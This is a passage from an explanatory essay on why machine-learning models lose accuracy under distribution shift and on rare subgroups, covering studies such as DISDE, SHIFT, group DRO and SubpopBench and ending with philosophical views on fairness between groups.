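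The West Virginia model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. The model's inputs did not include education, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Cai and colleagues then added education and trained a new model, still using only West Virginia data. It was 70% accurate in Maryland.

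Reweighting would have been the wrong remedy there, because giving more weight to the West Virginians who most resemble Marylanders would still have taught the model West Virginia's relation between features and employment. Reweighting did work for the sample with too many young people, since that sample also contained older people and the relation had hardly changed. It could not have helped the model trained only on young people, whose data had no older people to reweight.

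An analyst cannot choose a remedy from the size of each term alone. In the sample with too many young people, unfamiliar cases accounted for more of the loss than familiar but hard ones, yet reweighting still raised accuracy by 11 points. The analyst also has to check whether the training data contain any of the cases in question. The figures of 80% and 73% come from different starting samples, so they do not show that reweighting works better than new data.

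Fixing one cause of a fall in accuracy can make another worse. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a method that trains a network to represent source and target images so that they are hard to tell apart. On satellite images, ordinary training lost 7.4 points to changes in the mix of image features and almost nothing to a changed relation between those features and land use. DANN cut the loss from the mix to 1.7 points, but the loss from the changed relation rose to 5.3. Forcing the two sets of images to look alike had made the same internal features correspond to different land uses in each set. DANN did no better than ordinary training on the target images overall.

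### How often does the relation change?

In tabular data about people and events, changed relations seem to be the usual cause of large falls in accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to models that predict income, insurance coverage, house moves, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. In 87% of the 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80%).

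| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy | Part due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

The last row shows the only natural shift in which Liu and colleagues found a prominent effect from the mix of features. It is also the only one that follows a population over time, which is when a developer would most often worry about a changing mix, but one example is too few to establish a pattern.

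Changes in population may still matter often, despite the 87% figure. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations change so often in tabular data because important features are missing, and a missing feature can make a change of mix look like a changed relation, as happened with education in Maryland. Similarly, when they added a census variable for ability to speak English, the fall from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They also counted only large falls, which may overrepresent some causes.

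Their results for demographic groups are more reassuring. They trained models on the largest group in each of five standard datasets, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. The models made only a few more errors than the best model for the smallest group would have made, which suggests that the relation between features and outcome was much the same in both groups. That relation differed far more between places than between these groups.

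Even a few labelled cases from the new population can help when the relation has changed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. They wrote each row of census data as text, used a language model to convert it into numbers, and trained a small network on the result. Adjusting that network with 32 labelled cases from the new state improved its predictions of public insurance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst shifts. The gains were larger where the relation had changed more.

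### When the average barely moves

DISDE explains a fall in the average, so it offers little help when a large loss in one group barely affects the average. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, with an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. That two-point fall could come entirely from a tenth of the patients, for whom accuracy would have fallen by 20 points.

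Their method, SHIFT, tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered a large loss of accuracy. The analyst chooses in advance how large a subgroup must be (5% of cases, for instance) and how large a loss matters. SHIFT uses half of the data to search for the combination of features where accuracy fell most, and the other half to test whether the loss there is real. The test needs fresh cases because a search through many subgroups will always turn up some that look bad by chance. SHIFT runs one test for losses due to a changed mix of features and another for losses due to a changed relation. Accuracy in a subgroup can fall because the mix of cases inside it has changed, which the two-group arithmetic does not cover.

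If either test finds a problem, SHIFT searches for features that could explain it. It flags a feature when the data do not rule out a shift in that feature as the explanation. With little data, it can rule out fewer explanations, so an analyst should treat a flagged feature as a lead to investigate.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to two real moves:

- A model for predicting public insurance coverage moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points.
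- A readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average. In a subgroup making up 42% of the new hospital's data, it fell by 15.4 points.

In the hospital case, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of loss. Singh and colleagues found that the hospitals had extracted this figure differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the changed mix of features no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Retraining the model on the new hospital's patients might have hidden this error without fixing it.

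For the insurance model, Singh and colleagues compared ordinary retraining with an update that changed only the affected subgroup and the demographic features that SHIFT had flagged. The targeted update had an overall AUC of 0.748, against 0.730 for ordinary retraining and 0.692 for the original model. In a subgroup that ordinary retraining had harmed, the AUC was 0.66 after the targeted update and 0.42 after ordinary retraining. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so this is encouraging but weak evidence for targeted updates.

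In both real cases the average had already fallen noticeably, so neither shows SHIFT finding a problem hidden behind a stable average. SHIFT can also miss problems, so a negative result does not show that every subgroup is safe. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a harmful change of mix in 94% of datasets but a harmful change of relation in only 56%. Two standard tests did worse on both.

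### A hospital model whose patients were not the problem

The most direct check on whether a changed population explains a decline comes from a study at the University of Michigan's hospital. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) evaluated a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They tested it on patients from 2019–20 using the hospital's research database, then ran it daily on patients in 2020–21 using a live data feed. Clinicians did not see the predictions, so the model could not affect anyone's care.

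The model did slightly worse in live use, but both the year and the source of the data had changed. Ötles and colleagues therefore also extracted the 2020–21 records from the research database. This gave them one comparison in which only the year differed and another in which only the data source did.

| Patients | Source of data | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
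| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

With the data source held constant, the AUC rose by 0.005 from one year to the next, but switching to the live feed lowered it by 0.016. The main cause of the decline was therefore the way the data reached the model, not a change in patients or their care. Medication histories were the biggest problem. In the first half of the year, using the research version of these records instead of the live version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787.

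The differences are small, and the second year had only 188 infections among 26,864 hospital stays. The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the model may not have become worse at ranking patients.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, leads to the opposite conclusion, because almost all of its deterioration came with the new year. But this change is weak evidence about the quality of the model's decisions, because the model's outputs could help to rank patients by risk but were not usable as probabilities. A prediction of 0.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.007, far better than any of the figures in the table.

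The study is also a weak test of how a large change in population would affect a model, because the population hardly changed. Only 116 of the model's 8,070 features differed significantly between the two years, and none of the 124 demographic features did. But the study shows that a model's performance can decline while its population stays much the same. Like the miscounted emergency visits, this result gives analysts a reason to check how the data were extracted before reweighting groups.

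### Evaluation without labels

All these methods need labelled cases from the new population to be completed, and labels often arrive late or not at all. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Some of the work can be done without the new labels. If the new records show each person's group, the analyst can reweight the old group accuracies, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its face recognition error rates. The first step of DISDE, which measures the effect of familiar but hard cases, also needs labels only from the old population. Both calculations estimate how the changed mix alone would affect accuracy.

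Another approach, *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025), uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate how likely each prediction is to be correct. It does this with a simple formula fitted to labelled source cases that the model did not train on. Averaging these estimates over the new, unlabelled cases gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on them. A statistical test then compares this average with the same average for the original test set. The result is "suitable" if the evidence shows that accuracy has not fallen by more than an agreed margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

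Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with the margin set to zero. The filter never marked the model as suitable in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy was more than three points lower on the new images than on the test images. It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. It also often gave an inconclusive result when accuracy had risen slightly, because it requires positive evidence that a model is suitable.

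No method of this kind can detect a change in how features relate to outcomes if the features themselves stay the same, because the unlabelled data and the model's confidence would not change. Such methods would therefore have largely missed the problem with the Maryland model. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to changes in the mix of features, and to average accuracy. Even within those limits, their guarantee against false approval requires the estimated chances of being correct to match reality in the new population, which nobody can confirm without labels. Meeting this requirement is easier if the new population differs from the old one only in its mixture of subgroups, because the developer can then use the source data to make the estimates reliable within each identifiable subgroup.

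Pouget and colleagues recommend periodically collecting a small labelled sample from the new population. If the filter overestimates accuracy by four points on that sample and by one point on the original test set, it underestimates the fall in accuracy by three points. A developer who would accept a five-point fall should then set the margin at two points. When accuracy is around 85%, a sample of 200 cases gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a large fall in the average. But if a rare group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of that size will contain only about ten of its members, so the developer would have to sample the group deliberately to measure accuracy for it.

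## Why are models less accurate on rare groups, and does weighting them more in training help?

A model can be inaccurate on a rare group for several reasons, and giving the group more weight in training helps with only some of them. Weighting helps most when the model relies on a shortcut that works for the common groups but not for the rare one. It does little when the group's records contain too little information to predict the outcome, and it is a weak substitute for more examples.

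In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is error that depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. Bias is error from using a type of model that cannot fit the group well, whichever cases it is trained on. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same features. Larger samples reduce variance and a better-suited model reduces bias, but only additional features reduce noise.

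### Too few examples

Variance tends to be high for a rare group because the model has few examples of it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with the formula

error on group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from all groups together, and the other symbols are constants estimated from data. The first term shrinks only as the group's own examples increase. The second shrinks as examples from any group increase, and δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

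Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets. In one, a model classified whether the subject of a small photograph moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The second term was close to zero, so adding photographs of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals. The estimated p for animals was 0.47, which means that doubling the number of animal photographs cuts the error by about 28%, and halving the error takes 4.4 times as many. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, p was only 0.20, so halving the error, measured in that dataset as one minus the AUC, would take 32 times as many images. These figures are rough because quite different constants can fit the same data.

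Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data, which is why *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) could not fit the formula reliably in some cases, such as the division by gender in MIMIC, a collection of US hospital data. The effect of a group's share on its accuracy was closely related to the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network produces for each case. If two groups look alike in that representation, an example from one is probably almost as useful for the other.

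Models are therefore not always less accurate on rare groups. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained a model on the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital. Its AUC was 0.82 for Black patients, who were 4% of the total, and 0.80 for White patients, who were more than half. It was only 0.73 for patients aged 18 to 30. That group had 24,638 patients, but only about 170 died, so the model had few deaths to learn from.

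### Features that predict less well for some groups

The same model also had an AUC of 0.73 for patients aged 75 to 90, of whom about 1,400 died. With that many deaths in the data, a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation. It may be harder to predict from the records which older patients will die, and Chen and colleagues would count that difficulty as noise.

Suppose the best possible predictor would be right for 90% of one group and 80% of another. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new information, no model can make the two error rates equal except by adding errors that the best predictor would not make. Neither more examples nor different weights can close this gap. Some noise is pure chance, but some comes from unrecorded facts. Measuring those facts can remove that part of the noise, as adding education to the employment model did in Maryland.

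A developer can get some idea of why a model is less accurate on a group by training it on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. If the error is still falling at the full sample size, more examples should help. If it has levelled off, the developer needs new features or a different type of model. Chen and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate where a curve will level off, because at practical sample sizes most of the error is usually the part that shrinks with more data. To decide which features to collect, they suggest grouping similar people into clusters and finding those where error differs most between groups. In their study of intensive-care records, accuracy in predicting the deaths of cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between groups.

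### Training that gives up rare cases

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can reduce accuracy on a rare group in exchange for a small gain elsewhere. Suppose the rare group makes up 5% of the training data. A change to the model that corrects 10% of the rare group's cases adds 0.5 points to average accuracy. But if the change also lowers accuracy on the common group by more than 0.53 points, average accuracy falls overall.

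Large neural networks can often avoid this conflict by fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues prevented that by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values. With this penalty, ordinary training on the Waterbirds data reached a training accuracy of 97.6% on average but only 35.7% on the worst group. Training to minimise the worst group's loss, with the same penalty, reached 99.1% on average and 97.5% on the worst group, so the network could fit the rare group as well as the others. Ordinary training did not fit the rare group because it contributed so little to the average loss that fitting it would have reduced the loss by less than the larger parameters increased the penalty.

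### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. In Waterbirds, that feature is the background, which matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images of each kind. The approximate numbers of training images are below, with the two figures for water backgrounds calculated from that 95% rate.

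| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of these images but wrong for every waterbird over land and every landbird over water.

Trained with standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds over land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had apparently fitted the rare training images using details that did not carry over to new ones, while still relying on the background for other images.

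Having more examples of a rare group does not necessarily solve this problem. The CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 images, about 25 times the number of waterbirds over land in Waterbirds. Yet worst-group accuracy was even lower on CelebA, at 41.1%. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but sex is a strong clue to hair colour in CelebA, where about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond.

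Kim and colleagues observed a related problem in a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that makes a prediction for a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In their simulation, two of the four groups supplied 90% of the labelled rows. For a typical case from a common group, 97% of the weight in the prediction came from rows of the same group. For a typical case from a rare group, only 23% did, so the prediction depended mainly on rows from other groups.

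### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues use one formula to describe several ways in which skewed training data can mislead a model. They treat an input x as a combination of core features, which identify the label in any population, and attributes a, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label y as

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

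The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume is the same in training and in use. The second is the extra evidence from the attributes, and the third is how common the label is. Skewed training data distort the second and third.

The Waterbirds counts show how large the distortion can be. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images. Water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds but only 26% of all birds. Ignoring the bird's appearance, a water background therefore multiplies the probability of a waterbird by about 3.7, to 85%, while a land background reduces it to less than 2%. In the balanced test set, the background provides no information about the type of bird, so it should not change the probability. A model that still adjusts for background as it did in training will need very strong evidence from the bird itself to recognise a waterbird on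 land.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of shift, which often occur together.

| Type | Problem in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a particular label | Waterbirds over water |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare among cases with the same label | Chest X-rays with few patients from some groups |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | Hospital notes for predicting death |
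| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing altogether | Photographs of living things from unfamiliar subclasses |

### How the training remedies work

Reweighting multiplies each training example's loss by a weight that depends on the example's group. To prepare a model for a target population, a developer sets each group's weight to its share of that population divided by its share of the training data. If a group makes up 5% of the training data and 30% of the target population, each of its examples gets a weight of 6, and each example outside the group gets about 0.74.

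The weighted average is a correct estimate of the loss on the target population, but it is less precise because it gives extra weight to a group with only 50 examples. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average of the 1,000 training examples in this case is only as precise as an unweighted average of about 430 examples drawn in the target proportions.

Resampling has a similar effect to weighting. The developer either repeats examples from the rare group (oversampling) or discards examples from the common group (undersampling). Undersampling avoids heavy repetition but loses the information in the discarded examples.

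Neither method does much for a network that fits its training data perfectly, because any weight multiplied by a loss of zero is still zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that developers must stop the network from fitting every example, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by ending training early.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training so as to minimise the loss on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

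1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small number and the loss is the model's loss on that example. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, making a larger adjustment if the group has a higher weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

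Suppose there are two groups, with losses that stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.01. After 50 draws from each group, the harder group's weight rises from 50% to about 60%. In practice, its loss should fall as the model adapts, which slows the rise. Unlike reweighting by group size, group DRO adjusts the weights according to the model's loss on each group.

A model can have a low training loss on a small group and still be less accurate on new examples from that group. With a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with a drop of 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C / √n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant the developer chooses and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, to make training focus more on small groups. This raised worst-group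 accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training data. The developer trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count for more. If the first model relies on the background, many of its errors will be on birds in unusual places. But some will be on mislabelled or inherently difficult images, and JTT gives those more weight too.

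Last-layer retraining changes only the final step of a network. The earlier layers convert an image into features, and the last layer combines the features into a prediction. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the best-known version, the developer trains the whole network as usual, freezes the earlier layers, and fits a new last layer on a separate dataset in which every group is equally common. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary training often produces features that describe the bird well even when the original last layer relies too heavily on the background. DFR needs group labels only for the separate dataset, which can be much smaller than the training set.

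Sagawa and colleagues compared three of these approaches with known groups. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the rarest group is sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

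| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7%, 97.0% | 47.8%, 94.9% | 66.4%, 82.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0%, 95.1% | 83.3%, 92.9% | 64.8%, 81.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.4%, 93.5% | 88.9%, 92.9% | 77.7%, 81.4% |

Equal sampling provided most of the benefit on the two image datasets but made both figures worse on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it gave the rare group too much weight there, which reduced accuracy on the other groups.

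### SubpopBench's results without group labels

Developers often do not know which group each training example belongs to. SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues' comparison of 20 algorithms, includes this situation. Its 12 datasets contain photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 16 randomly chosen settings, picked the best, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

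In the main results, the algorithms had no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups used the class labels instead. Group DRO, for example, prioritized the worst-performing class, such as all waterbirds, rather than a smaller group within it, such as waterbirds over land.

| Training method | Mean worst-group accuracy over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.9% |
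| Just Train Twice | 60.1% |
| Reweighting | 63.6% |
| Resampling | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 66.2% |

These means depend heavily on a few datasets. Worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was 41.7% with ordinary training, 74.7% with group DRO and 75.8% with DFR. CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of group DRO's total gain. DFR gained between 11 and 34 points on CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and a second X-ray collection, but averaged 0.6 points worse than ordinary training on the other eight datasets. A developer should therefore not expect a gain of six points on a new problem.

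The type of shift explains much of this difference. Yang and colleagues separately tested the effects of balancing the data used to train the earlier layers and balancing the data used to train the last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, relative to ordinary training.

| Type of shift | Balanced data for the earlier layers | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
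| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With a spurious correlation or a rare label, the network already has useful features and needs to combine them differently. With attribute imbalance, the problem seems to be the features themselves, and balanced data improved them only slightly. When an attribute is missing from the training data, there are no examples to reweight.

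The poor result for attribute imbalance may be partly due to missing group labels. In Yang and colleagues' main results, group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, which they place in this category. Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the true groups and gained 11 points on the same dataset.

Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy also improved consistently when they started from image networks pretrained on larger and more varied collections of photographs, a change that has nothing to do with groups.

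### What has changed since 2023

Methods have continued to improve on the standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' ProME, published in August 2026, needs group labels only for a validation set. It splits the training examples by how clearly the network assigns each to its correct class, then trains the network to work well on both halves. The developer saves several versions of the network during training, retrains the last layer of each, and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy after retraining. Choosing before retraining can discard a network that has good features but a poor last layer. ProME raised mean worst-group accuracy to 87.0%, from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The earlier figures come from other papers with their own procedures, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

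Kim and colleagues recently extended these remedies to a tabular foundation model, adjusting only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total) with a version of group DRO that estimates the groups from the data. In their simulation, the weight that a typical rare case received from its own group rose from 23% to 56%. Across five real datasets, worst-group accuracy also rose substantially on average, while mean group accuracy remained competitive. Pretraining had not removed the problem, but a small adjustment made better use of the representation the model had already learned.

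Researchers have also questioned whether equal groups are the right goal. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* trained models on 343 different mixes of four groups for each of its datasets. Many unequal mixes did as well as the equal one, and some did better. The paper also derives a formula for the change in mix that should raise group-balanced accuracy fastest, based on how easily a model can distinguish each attribute. On one artificial set of bird images, oversampling to make the groups equal left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.6% compared with 37.6%. Oversampling towards the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%. (The paper's figures for ordinary undersampling contain an error, since they put the worst group above the mean of all the groups.)

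None of these papers repeats SubpopBench's comparison across 12 datasets, and much of the progress is on Waterbirds and CelebA, where spurious correlations are the main problem. The papers therefore give little reason to revise the 2023 finding that these remedies do not help with attributes missing from the training data.

### The cost in average accuracy

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, Shen and Zhao (2025) attribute such losses to a mismatch between the population a model is trained for and the one it is tested on. If the test population has the same mix of groups as the training data, the correct weight for every example is 1, and any other weights prepare the model for a different population.

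It may therefore be reasonable to accept lower average accuracy to protect against a change in the mix of groups. On CelebA, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points. Like Model B, it could have the higher average accuracy if the rare group became more common.

However, a mismatch cannot explain every loss. Equal sampling on MultiNLI lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. Higher worst-group accuracy can also come with lower precision, meaning a smaller fraction of the cases a model flags are real.

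### Weak results in clinical prediction

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives for predicting death, long stays and readmission from hospital records. The alternatives were training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in the training data, choosing settings by the worst group's performance, and using several forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Groups were defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives improved on ordinary training for patients overall, for the worst group or for individual groups.

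In the Stanford model for deaths in hospital, balancing the data made the predicted probabilities more accurate for Black patients, reducing the average calibration error from 0.0065 to about 0.003. But some forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) made predictions worse for younger patients when the groups were based on age.

The studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with SubpopBench's large gains on chest X-rays. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels the model chose. Giving a rare label more weight makes the model choose it more often, which can greatly improve accuracy on the cases that have it. Pfohl and colleagues used the AUC, calibration error and average loss. The AUC depends only on how well the model ranks patients, so choosing the rare label more readily does not improve it. Some of the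 gain on X-rays could therefore come from a different cut-off for choosing the label, which a developer can change without retraining.

The groups may also have differed in a way that reweighting could not fix. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between features and outcomes was similar across demographic groups in several standard datasets. If that was also true of these patients, ordinary training did not create a harmful shortcut that reweighting could remove. Pfohl and colleagues note that they mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, with groups based on one attribute at a time. The alternatives might do better with less data or much rarer groups.

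### When the rare group itself changes

Group DRO protects a model against changes in group shares, but it assumes that the cases within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this assumption with blond men in CelebA. None of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. The existing method that did best on the original data fell further, from 91.0% to 56.3%.

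The paper proposes an extension of group DRO that, during training, slightly changes the network's internal features for each example in the direction that increases the loss most. The permitted change is proportional to 1 / √n_g, so it is larger for smaller groups, whose few examples are less likely to represent the whole group. This method reduced the damage considerably, but its worst-group accuracy still fell from 90.4% on the original data to 72.1% on the altered data.

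A developer who gives a small group a high weight relies heavily on the members who happen to be in the training data. If those members are not typical of the group, the extra weight can reinforce the model's mistakes about it.

### Reweighting or collecting more data?

Rolf and colleagues compared these two options. They kept the total number of training examples fixed, varied the share from each group, and trained models with and without reweighting or group DRO. These methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and their benefit shrank as the mix of examples improved. Even when one group was almost absent, they helped less than a better mix would have. Reweighting had little effect on two datasets of personal records, where the models were collections of decision trees, and it increased the error on a set of book reviews.

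Rolf and colleagues prove that, unless a developer's weights already have a particular optimal form, some other mix of the same number of examples gives an equally correct but more precise estimate of the weighted loss. In the earlier example, 300 rare cases and 700 common ones would give a more precise estimate than 50 rare cases weighted by 6 and 950 common ones weighted by 0.74.

Collecting extra examples from a rare group can even raise average accuracy. If the formula for a group's error holds with the same p for every group, the best share of the training data for group g is proportional to

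(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and σ is the same for all groups. With two groups, its best share of the training data is about 12% if p is 0.5 and 19% if p is 1. The group counts for little in the average, but each new example reduces its error by more than another example would reduce the common group's.

Rolf and colleagues report that after *Gender Shades*, companies collected more data for the groups on which their face analysis did badly. This reduced those errors and often raised overall accuracy.

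Working out in advance how many examples to collect from each group is harder. Rolf and colleagues simulated this decision with history and fantasy book reviews. They fitted the error formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error on the worse-predicted genre than either equal numbers or the genres' natural shares, without raising the overall error. But when they repeated the exercise ten times for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A developer would do better to collect data in stages and check each group's error after every stage than to rely on a single forecast.

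Collecting new data also carries risks that reweighting avoids. Rolf and colleagues warn that seeking out members of a particular group can subject them to extra surveillance or bypass their consent. More records also will not help much if the features or labels do not measure the same thing in every group.

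## When is lower accuracy for a rare group unfair?

Better data and different training methods cost money and can lower accuracy for other people. Whether a developer ought to accept those costs depends on what is wrong with serving a rare group badly. Critics of a model like Model A could be making any of three complaints:

- The rare group gets worse predictions than the common group.
- The average hid this from the people who chose the model.
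- Nobody acted until the group had grown enough to lower the average.

The complaint about worse predictions is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether anyone could have made better ones and who would have been worse off as a result. The complaint about concealment can be justified even if no better model was possible, because a hospital that knew about the gap could have asked a doctor to check the model's predictions for the rare group.

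The complaint about timing arises because an average weights each group's error rate by the group's size. As the rare group grows from 5% to 30% of 1,000 users, Model A's errors on it rise from 20 to 120, but each member's chance of an error stays at 40%. The growth makes the problem more urgent because six times as many people suffer an error, but no member has a stronger complaint than the first 50 had.

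### Four views of what to aim for

The choice between Model A and Model B is a question of distributive justice, the branch of ethics about how to share benefits and burdens. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) compares three outcomes, with numbers for how well off people are: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality prefers the first outcome. A utilitarian, who cares only about total benefit, ranks it last because its total is slightly lower than the third's. Parfit thinks most people care about both equality and total benefit, and would rank the second outcome first and the third last.

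The best argument for maximising the total is that everyone's benefit counts the same. When the rare group makes up 5% of 1,000 cases, switching from Model A to Model B gives that group about 12 more correct predictions and the common group 38 fewer. Anyone who prefers Model B has to explain why 38 people should suffer errors so that 12 others can avoid them. But utilitarians add up harms rather than errors, so they too should choose Model B if an error does more than about three times as much harm to a member of the rare group as to a member of the common group.

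Egalitarians want accuracy to be equal across groups. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler et al., 2021) defends this view by arguing that nobody obviously deserves or needs a higher chance of a wrong prediction than anyone else. According to Parfit, some egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, even if nobody caused it, while others think it is unjust, which requires that someone could have acted differently.

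A third view is that the worst-off group should be as well off as possible. This is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The equivalent in machine learning is minimax fairness, which makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that this is never worse for any group than equalising error rates. Suppose a model has an error rate of 15% for every group. No group can have a higher error rate than that under the minimax model, because the equal-error model would then have a lower maximum.

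Minimax fairness can require a large loss of accuracy for one group in return for a small gain for another. By this standard, a model that is 61% accurate for both groups is better than Model A, which is 96% accurate for one and 60% for the other. Minimax fairness also prioritizes the group with the lowest accuracy, which could be the blond men in CelebA, whereas Rawls was concerned with people who are worst off in life. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, in which case a minimax method gives them no priority.

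Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they do not value equality for its own sake. Parfit illustrates the idea of urgency with Thomas Nagel's example of a family choosing between a city, where their disabled child would get special treatment, and a suburb, where their healthy child would gain more. Giving priority to the disabled child can justify choosing the city, even though the benefit there is smaller. However, as Kuppler and colleagues note, enough small benefits to well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to someone badly off. If an error on a rare case counts five times as much as one on a common case, Model B is better when the rare group's share is 5%, but Model A is better when it is 1%.

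| Aim | Better model at a rare-group share of 5% | Better model at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct predictions | A | B |
| Equal accuracy | B | B |
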